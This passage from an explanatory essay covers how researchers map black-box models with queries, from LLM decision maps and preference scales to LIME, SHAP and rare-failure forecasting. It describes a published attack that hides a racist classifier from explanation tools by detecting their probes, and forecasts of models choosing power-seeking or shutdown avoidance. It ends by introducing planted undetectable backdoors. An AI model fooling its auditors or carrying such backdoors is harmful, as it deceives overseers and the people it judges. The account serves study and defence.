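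These models are now old, and the maps of a newer one look much more orderly. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 60 examples of each of 20 two-dimensional tasks and had it label a 20-by-20 grid of points. They compared its maps with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers trained on the same examples. The closest was a Gaussian process, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid points. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near the boundaries. Distance-based methods were also the best matches for a second model, Qwen3-235B.

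It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over ten shuffled runs, which removes much of the raggedness that Zhao and colleagues saw in single maps. They also asked for about 100 labels in each query, rather than one at a time as Zhao and colleagues did, so Claude's earlier labels were in its context when it produced later ones. Together, these differences make it impossible to compare the smoothness of the two sets of maps.

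*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found the same resemblance to nearest-neighbour methods on real text. It compared GPT-4o-mini and two small open models with simple classifiers on six datasets, and the language models behaved more like nearest-neighbour classifiers than like logistic regression.

Claude's behaviour was very different on wider tables. On real datasets with more than two columns, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with it on more than 64.8% of predictions. When Garnelo and Czarnecki used random combinations of the original columns to vary a table's width, Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as they added columns. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. Its accuracy also fell when they spread two-dimensional data over as many as 64 columns, which left the underlying task unchanged. Two-column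 data is the easiest to map, and the model's behaviour is easiest to describe there, so these maps are a poor guide to its behaviour on an ordinary table. These results apply to a model answering directly, without tools. An AI agent that can run code could train a classifier instead.

Another complication is that a map made with familiar data can show what the model remembers instead of what it learned from the examples in the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked Claude to label the missing cases. A classifier that learns only from the prompt can't use a label it has never seen, but Claude recovered the original labels of two famous datasets almost perfectly.

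They also asked Claude to state the rule it was using on the two-dimensional tasks. The stated rule did not match the true pattern in 14 of 20 tasks, including four in which Claude's predictions largely matched it. Like the results of Mayne and colleagues, this is a reason to map a model's answers instead of asking the model to describe them.

### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Some investigators want to map a model's preferences among hundreds of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. These outcomes have no numeric scale, but the model can choose between two at a time, and the investigator can fit a scale to its choices.

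*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) mapped the preferences of 23 language models among 500 outcomes. Each prompt described two outcomes as options A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. The researchers repeated each comparison with the options swapped and combined the counts. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, a program chose the pairs likely to be most informative.

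They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that 500 means and variances summarise the choices between all those pairs.

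The fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

Critics of such studies object that a model's choices can shift with the wording and order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that framing affects the answers, so they present the options in both orders and combine the results. This corrects for the effect of order but also hides it. Suppose a model always answers "A" when two outcomes are close in value. It chooses x every time in one order and y every time in the other, so the combined result is 50%. A model that is indifferent and answers at random also gets 50%. The Thurstonian model treats the two cases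 alike, but reporting the two orders separately would distinguish them.

A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out the objection about wording either. A model could give one consistent ranking of all 500 outcomes when asked which it would "prefer" and a different, equally consistent ranking when asked which is "better for the world". The study gives good evidence that large models answer this kind of question consistently, but weaker evidence that they have the same preferences when they do something other than answer "A" or "B", especially if a model can recognise a bare choice between two sentences as a test.

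### Searching for the limits of knowledge and reliability

A fixed set of questions can miss the topics on which a model is unreliable, so some recent methods choose each question based on the previous answers. Papers on these methods often describe the goal as finding the model's "boundary", though Liang and colleagues point out that some research on language models uses the term only as a metaphor.

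*Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The language model GLM-4-9B writes questions, the program chooses one, and a smaller target model answers it. The program computes the answer's entropy, which is high when the target model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The reward is the absolute change in entropy since the previous answer. The program usually picks the question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks one at random. The method needs the target model's token probabilities, so label access isn't enough.

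Wang and Lu classify a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy is at most 40, and as beyond it if the entropy is at least 170. They tested ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA 7B-Chat, all small and old models. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 answers fell between the two thresholds. They also ran 1,000 episodes of 50 questions each, up to 50,000 questions in total. The average entropy fell below 40 with their method, and did so sooner with questions from human experts. It did not fall below 40 with random questions from a science book.

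They tested entropy itself on three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The average of its success rates on the two types ranged from 66.6% to 70.2%, compared with 61.5% to 63.1% for the best alternative on each set.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of ignorance, though. One of the questions supposedly beyond a model's knowledge is "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", which has many good answers. A confident mistake has low entropy, so it counts as knowledge. Answer length probably affects the results too. The entropy of a single choice among 100,000 tokens can't exceed 17, even measured in bits, so values such as 170 must be totals over many tokens, and longer answers will tend to have higher totals. The gap between the two groups may partly come from comparing short factual answers with long discussions.

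The search rule also differs from those used to find a classifier's boundary. HopSkipJump spends most of its queries close to the boundary, while this rule rewards large changes in entropy, which encourages jumps between very easy and very open questions. That may be another reason so few answers landed between the thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds based on their reading of the results, and moving them would move the "boundary" without changing the model's answers.

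Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust a Black-box LLM?*, search for topics on which a model gives biased answers. They start from a network of 871,854 Wikipedia categories, in which links join related topics. If a model is biased on one topic, they expect it to be biased on some of its neighbours too. Several search programs move through the network, each choosing the neighbouring topic with the highest expected reward. The programs earn reward for finding a biased topic and lose some for every topic they test. A penalty also discourages them from testing topics that another program has already covered.

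Zhou and colleagues trained biases into Llama-2, Vicuna and Falcon to know in advance which topics the method should find (a later section discusses such tests). With one search program and at most 100 steps, the method found 54% to 91% of the biased topics, depending on the model and subject. In a separate comparison on three subjects, it succeeded in 90% to 96% of cases, while a search that followed the links as deep as they went succeeded in 8% to 11%.

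The paper reports that a search takes about 10 to 30 "query interactions" on networks of more than 1,000 topics. This figure seems to count topics tested rather than questions asked, because testing one topic takes several questions. The program also appears to need the model's answers about neighbouring topics before it can choose between them, so the true number of queries is probably much higher.

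The word "boundary" fits better here than it does for entropy. Linked topics are neighbours, so a link between a biased topic and an unbiased one is like a pair of similar pictures with different labels. But the method returns a list of biased topics and doesn't search for those links. It also treats bias as a property of a whole topic, although a model may answer one question about immigration fairly and another unfairly.

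Researchers can also predict a model's reliability without any search. In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from Qwen2-7B, Qwen-flash and Doubao-flash to tens of thousands of medical and financial exam questions. They trained a small network to predict a confidence score from a question, the model's answer and the answer's probability. Two thresholds on this score then sort the answers into "know", "partly know" and "don't know".

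On the medical questions, this network had an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the answer's probability alone. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and here it gives the three categories equal weight. The advantage was larger on the financial questions, where the network scored 0.64 to 0.69 and the probability alone scored 0.31 to 0.57. The decision boundary in this method belongs to the small network rather than the language model, and it can be wrong about the language model wherever new questions differ from the exam questions used in training.

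## Fitting a simpler model to the recorded answers

A record of 10,000 queries is hard to read, so researchers condense it into a surrogate model, which a person can read and use to predict the original model's output for untried inputs. The formulas that GPT-6 Astra fitted to clinical models in Liu and Yang's study are an example. A surrogate's fidelity is how often its output matches the original model's on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, explain that researchers measure fidelity like accuracy, but use the original model's answers in place of the correct ones. Copying the original model's mistakes therefore raises a surrogate's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

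The set of inputs matters as much as the percentage. Here are two surrogates for network A, tested on points spread evenly over two different squares:

| Surrogate | Both inputs from 0 to 1 | Both inputs from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" when x1 + x2 is above 1 | 100% | 81% |
| "Yes" when x1 or x2 is above 1 | 50% | 97% |

The first rule fails where one input is negative, as in the first section's example. The second rule fails only in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which covers half of the small square and 1/32 of the large one.

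### Decision trees

The second rule is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label. Most algorithms grow trees from a fixed set of examples. Each test divides the examples, so few are left for choosing the tests near the bottom. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage with an early method called TREPAN, which queries a trained network whenever it needs more examples:

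- Label the training examples with the network's answers instead of the true ones.
- Pick the branch where further growth could raise fidelity most. Its priority is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that the tree currently gets wrong.
- Generate inputs that satisfy every test leading to that branch, drawing each value at random according to how common it is in the training data, and query the network with them.
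- Choose the next test using at least 1,000 examples and queries. A test can require at least m of n conditions to hold.
- Stop when almost all inputs in a branch get the same label, or when the tree has 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik compared the trees with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the true labels. The last column below isn't in their paper. It follows from the other figures if each task has two classes:

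| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |

The promoter tree's fidelity is 85.7%. A perfect classifier that had never queried the network would match it 90.6% of the time, because the network is right that often. Some of the agreement on test data therefore reflects that the tree and the network both learned the task. Errors that the tree shares with the network are better evidence that it describes this particular network, and by that measure the heart disease tree is much better than the promoter tree.

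### Finite automata

Trees suit inputs with a fixed list of features. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its internal state, after each symbol. The natural surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each symbol. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav built such surrogates in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

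L* needs answers to two kinds of question. A membership question asks for the label of one string, which takes a single query. An equivalence question asks whether a proposed automaton labels every string correctly. If it doesn't, the answer must include a string it mislabels.

Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so a matching automaton needs at least two states. L* then extends both strings by one symbol. The network accepts "0" and "11" and rejects "10", so L* proposes a two-state automaton in which each 1 switches the state. If someone supplies a string that the automaton gets wrong, L* uses the string's ending to separate states it had wrongly merged, and continues.

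The equivalence question is the weak step because no finite number of queries can check infinitely many strings. The network in the example might reject everything longer than 50 symbols, and shorter queries would not reveal this. Testing random strings instead works badly when one label is rare. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Nearly all random strings are unbalanced, so an automaton that fails on deeply nested parentheses still agrees with the network almost every time. After 400 seconds of random testing, the automata handled parentheses nested only two or three deep.

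Weiss and colleagues did better than random testing by grouping the network's internal states into clusters, which gave them a second automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers queried the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string served as a counterexample. Otherwise, they split a cluster. The resulting automata handled nesting up to depth 8 and matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87% and 94% for random testing. But this method needs access to the network's internals and can't prove equivalence. In one experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

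The search for counterexamples can expose a network's errors even when the surrogate is inaccurate. Weiss and colleagues trained another network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the surrogate, an automaton, had grown to 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

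### LIME

A small tree or automaton can't reproduce everything a large image classifier does, so many investigators fit a surrogate around one input at a time. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a picture. It makes copies with random parts removed, queries the model with each copy, and fits a linear model g that minimises

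Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a changed copy of the original input x, z′ is a list of 1s and 0s recording which parts the copy keeps, and f(z) is the model's probability for the class in question. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The coefficients of g form the explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues use the complexity penalty Ω(g) to limit how many parts can have a non-zero coefficient.

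Take network A at (0.9, 0.9), where the answer is "yes", and let "removing" an input mean setting it to 0. With "yes" coded as 1, the label is 1 if both inputs are kept and 0 for the other three copies. If σ is such that each removal halves a copy's weight, the best fit is

g = −0.44 + 0.67z₁ + 0.67z₂

If all four copies have equal weight, both coefficients drop to 0.5. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the investigator chooses. The first formula also predicts −0.44 when both inputs are missing, which is impossible for a label or a probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting logits to avoid this mismatch, although the coefficients then relate less directly to the decision. For network A's score, the fit is exact and both coefficients are 0.9.

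LIME can expose faults in a classifier that has high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism".

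The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the model is strongly non-linear near the input. An investigator can detect this by measuring how closely the surrogate's answers match the model's on the changed copies.

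### Words in and words out

A translation system doesn't return one probability to explain but a whole sentence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, extended the local approach to such systems at MIT. Their method needs only the output text:

- A separate neural network generates variations of the input sentence, typically 100 for the translation tests.
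- The system translates each variation.
- For each word of the original translation, a logistic regression estimates how its appearance depends on which of the original input words are present.
- An optimiser divides the input and output words into groups, cutting as few strong links as possible and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

Researchers tested the method on a known fault by adding "However" to the English side of about 6,000 training pairs whose French side used the informal "tu". They then trained a translation system on these pairs mixed with a million ordinary ones. When the system translated a sentence starting with "However", the method linked that word to "tu". Removing "However" changed the translation to the formal register, which directly confirmed the link.

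The researchers also examined Microsoft's Azure translator, which had translated "dancer" in "The dancer is charming" as the feminine "danseuse". According to MIT News' *How neural networks think*, "charming" influenced that choice as much as "dancer" did. An easy way to test this is to change the adjective and see whether the translation becomes "danseur". Without such a test, the link is only as reliable as the regression and the generated sentences, some of which were odd, such as "Students know they looked forward to his meal."

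### SHAP values

SHAP also assigns a number to each input feature, but derives these numbers from game theory. If all the features start out missing and are added one at a time, a feature's SHAP value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. "Missing" usually means replaced by values from a background dataset, called the baseline.

For network A's label at (0.9, 0.9), with 0 as the baseline, the first input added changes nothing and the second changes the label from 0 to 1. Each input is added second in half the orders, so both SHAP values are 0.5. They add up to 1, the full change in the label, whereas LIME's coefficients of 0.67 add up to 1.33.

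Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this is the only way of dividing the output that has certain desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists three. Local accuracy means the values add up correctly, missingness means an absent feature gets zero, and consistency means a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes to depend on it more.

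*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if the copies have particular weights. Kernel SHAP uses those weights, so the investigator doesn't have to choose σ but still has to choose a baseline. Calculating exact Shapley values requires every combination of features, so Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of combinations.

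### When attributions do no better than guessing

People often read a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither reading is safe. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its values add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
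- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's value depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously near the input, and the baseline includes values outside the interval that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish inside that interval, and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

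SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model has some local behaviour, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Both refer to the worst case over all the possible models. The theorem states that

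specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the model also achieves 1.

An attribution that compares an input with a distant baseline may not show a user how small changes to the input affect the output. For example, let f(x) = x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. With a baseline of 1, the attribution at x = 0 is f(0) − f(1) = 0. The attribution is also 0 for the model −f and for a model that always returns 0. Yet raising x slightly from 0 increases the output of f, decreases the output of −f, and has no effect on the constant model.

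A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks cause this problem in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (a smoothed version) and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel usually has very little effect.

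They propose testing the question directly by changing the feature and querying the model again. If the output can't change faster than the input, a random search can check whether a 5% change in the input moves the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five queries give over 90% sensitivity for one feature. Ten features that can change together take roughly 20,000, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The direct test is practical for a narrow question but not for all the pixels of a photograph.

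*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features are nearly identical, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally good one on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two features. This matters more for general claims about models trained on a dataset than for claims about one fixed network.

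### A biased classifier with an innocent explanation

LIME and SHAP both probe a model with altered inputs, which can be easy to distinguish from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this to hide discrimination. They took a classifier that labelled defendants as high or low risk purely by race, then trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would generate. The combined system applied the racist rule to records the detector classified as real, and a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature to all others.

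The experiments used records of defendants, communities and loan applicants, with race or gender as the sensitive feature. When the harmless rule used one feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every held-out defendant and community and for 91% of loan applicants. The system's decisions matched the biased rule on every held-out real record.

The attack on SHAP was less complete. It removed the sensitive feature from first place for 84% of defendants, 85% of loan applicants and all communities. But the disguised systems matched the biased rule on only 91%, 80% and 75% of real records, respectively, so they were less biased than the original and the innocent explanation was partly true.

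The LIME result shows how fidelity can mislead. A surrogate based on the irrelevant feature would match the system almost perfectly on the altered copies, but only by chance on real records. An investigator who measured fidelity on both sets would notice the difference.

The attack depends on the detector being able to tell real records from altered ones. When Slack and colleagues used detectors that couldn't, LIME and SHAP both identified race as the most important feature. Generating more realistic copies should therefore make the attack harder. Changing the width of LIME's weighting made no difference. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the same attack. Changing only the race in a real record might also reveal whether the model uses race, because the detector could still classify the altered record as real.

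### What high fidelity shows

High fidelity on real records is good evidence of how the network will answer similar records, but not of how it reaches those answers. Craven and Shavlik's trees for congressional votes used about 11 tests each and matched the networks on 95.9% of test cases. A tree checks a few conditions in sequence and ignores the rest, while those networks computed weighted sums of all their inputs. Craven and Shavlik knew this because they had built the networks. Someone with only the queries and the tree could predict most of the answers, but couldn't tell whether the network followed the same steps.

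## How much of the input space the queries cover, and at what cost

A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each either on or off, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ such pictures, or about 10²³⁶. A computer that had sent a billion billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. With 256 shades of grey, the number of possible pictures rises to about 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

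If the network could be any function at all, each untested picture could still have any label, even after most of the pictures had been tested. Every map therefore depends on an assumption that connects tested inputs with untested ones. An investigator can assume that the output changes slowly as the input changes, that the inputs of interest come from a known distribution, or that the network belongs to a limited class of models. The assumption determines the coverage, which is the part of the possible or expected inputs that the queries support a conclusion about.

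### Limits on how fast the output changes

Suppose the score f changes by at most K per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖

If the label changes where the score is 0, and a query at x returns a score of s, then the label can't change within a distance of |s|/K from x. One query therefore gives the label of every input in a ball around x. Network A's slope is at most √2, so a score of 1 guarantees a "yes" everywhere within 1/√2, or about 0.71. This ball just touches the boundary when x is (1, 1), but doesn't reach it when x is (2, −3), where the network is less steep.

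This reasoning needs score access, because a label doesn't show whether s is large or barely above zero. It also needs a value for K, but queries give only a lower limit, the steepest slope found between any two of them, because the score may be steeper somewhere untested. Someone with the weights can calculate an upper limit.

Even when K is known, the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A ball of radius 1/2 has about 0.25% of the volume of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, so covering that cube takes at least 402 balls. By the same calculation, covering the cube takes at least 5 × 10⁶⁹ balls in 100 dimensions and 10⁸⁸⁹ in 784 dimensions. Doubling the radius reduces the minimum in 784 dimensions only to 10⁶⁵³.

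*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) points to a related obstacle, the concentration of distances. Two pictures of random pixels with 3,072 values each are typically 22.6 apart, rarely more than 1 above or below that. If an investigator has queried a million such pictures and draws a new one, the nearest queried picture will be about 21.5 away. That is barely closer than the others, so a rule that copies the nearest picture's answer has little basis for its prediction.

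### Why random noise reveals little

High-dimensional spaces also show concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes as most of the probability lying close to every large enough set. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) gives an explicit limit for black-and-white pictures. If a set contains at least half of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible 784-pixel pictures, the share of pictures that differ from every member of the set in more than a fraction ε of their pixels is at most e^(−2ε² × 784). For ε = 0.1, this limit is about one picture in six million, so almost every picture is within 78 pixel changes of a member of the set.

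Somepalli and colleagues apply the same idea to pixels with values between 0 and 1. They use an inequality from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* It implies that if a set fills at least half of the cube, the points within a distance ε of it fill at least

1 − e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

of the cube. For ε = 1 this is 99.3%, although opposite corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are 55 apart. Now take a network whose score runs from 0 to 1, and let m be its median score over the cube:

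- At least half of the cube has a score of m or less.
- At least 99.3% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from that half. The score can rise by at most K over that distance, so these points score at most m + K.
- The same argument with the other half shows that at least 99.3% of the cube scores at least m − K.
- At least 98.6% of random-pixel pictures therefore score within K of the median.

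For a general margin t instead of K, the probability is at least 1 − (K/πt) × e^(−πt²/K²). The lemma of Somepalli and colleagues has 2π in the exponent, but the correct factor from the inequality is π, as in the last line of their proof.

They write K as L/√n, where n is the number of input values. Opposite corners of the cube are √n apart, so L limits how much the score can change across the cube. They treat L as fixed, which matters a lot because K then shrinks as pictures get larger, and the score becomes nearly constant over almost the whole cube. With L = 1 and 3,072 input values, K would be 0.018.

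Trained networks can be far steeper than that. In the experiments of Paiton and colleagues, 46 of 100 pictures had a boundary within 0.1 after ordinary training. If the network gives such a picture's label a probability of 0.9, that probability must fall to 0.5 or less by the boundary, where the top two classes tie, so K is at least 4. A score between 0 and 1 is always within 4 of its median, so the lemma's bound adds no information about this network.

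In practice, the labels of noise are nearly constant, as the slices through random pixels showed. Somepalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs whose pixels had been shuffled. So the advice not to map a classifier with uniform noise is sound, but the experiments support it better than the lemma does. Perhaps these networks are steep near photographs and much flatter elsewhere, which a single K for the whole cube can't describe.

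### The rule of three

An investigator who knows which inputs to expect can ignore most of the cube. Suppose someone draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and none of the replies contains a certain failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ −ln(0.05)/3000 = 2.996/3000 ≈ 0.1%

If 3,000 queries produce no failures, the investigator can put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would give 3,000 clean replies less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n clean queries is about 3/n.

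The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so 3,000 queries give the same limit for network A as for a large language model. This makes the assumption much more useful than smoothness for large models. The number of queries needed depends on how rare the failure is. Putting the limit at one in a million takes three million queries without a failure.

The limit holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries. For example, the surrogate "yes when x1 + x2 is above 1" would match network A on all 3,000 points from the square between 0 and 1, but that result would not measure its errors on the larger square.

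The queries also have to be independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and the model treats all prompts from a template alike, they count as 30 queries and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Prompts that an investigator picks because they look difficult don't follow the users' distribution. They may be better for finding failures, but if none of them fails, the investigator still can't infer a failure rate for ordinary use.

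### Forecasting rarer behaviour

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. A model that fails on just under 0.1% of queries would fail almost a million times in a billion queries. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from small tests in which none occurred.

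They do this by measuring how probable the failure was for each prompt, even if it didn't happen. They call this number, p, the prompt's elicitation probability. The forecast then takes four steps:

- Measure p for each of m test prompts.
- Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
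- Extend the line to a share of 1/n, to forecast the worst of n prompts.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability p of at least e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻¹⁰, about 5 in 100,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 will reach e⁻²·⁵, or 8%. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures.

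The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

Jones and colleagues' main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. Measuring p takes one query but requires access to the model's scores. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

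The line-based forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The line-based forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The line-based method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

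Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in a whole deployment. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

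Without score access, the investigator has to sample each prompt repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts and 100 to 500 replies to each, at least a million replies in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's p would exceed 50%.

They also ran a less adversarial test of whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. When no tested system prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the average errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. Those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast, so the 0.05 average makes the method look a bit more useful than it is.

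The extrapolation assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that attackers may change their approach. They extrapolated over three orders of magnitude at most, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. The extrapolation also assumes that the worst prompts lie on the same line as the less bad ones. A trigger phrase unlike anything in the test set could break that pattern without affecting any of the ten scores that determine the line.

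### A limited class of models

The third assumption limits what kind of function the network can be. Suppose an investigator has a list of N candidate maps, one of which matches the network exactly. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs agrees with all of n random queries with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate survives is at most N times as large. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

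n = (ln N + 3) / ε

With a single candidate, the formula reduces to the rule of three. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of N, so long lists of candidates are feasible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ maps that take 1,000 bits to write down, but about 70,000 queries are enough to find one that is at least 99% accurate. If the candidates are all networks with 25 million weights of 32 bits each, the formula gives 55 billion queries, which is enough but may be far more than necessary.

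Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the version for infinite classes, which replaces ln N with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is. Kaneko calls the resulting limit loose for current language models. Even with enough queries, finding the matching candidate may take an unreasonably long time.

With a strong enough assumption about the class of functions a network belongs to, a finite number of queries can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a recurrent network behaves like a finite automaton with at most ten states, and the investigator's surrogate has two. If they differ, they must differ on some string of at most ten symbols. With two possible symbols there are 2,047 such strings, so querying them all can show that the surrogate matches the network on strings of any length. If the network actually has 60 states, those queries prove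 nothing about longer strings. Attackers who recover a network's weights from queries also need to know what kind of network they are querying.

### Behaviour that no efficient search can find

Someone who trains a network can break any of these assumptions deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the details.

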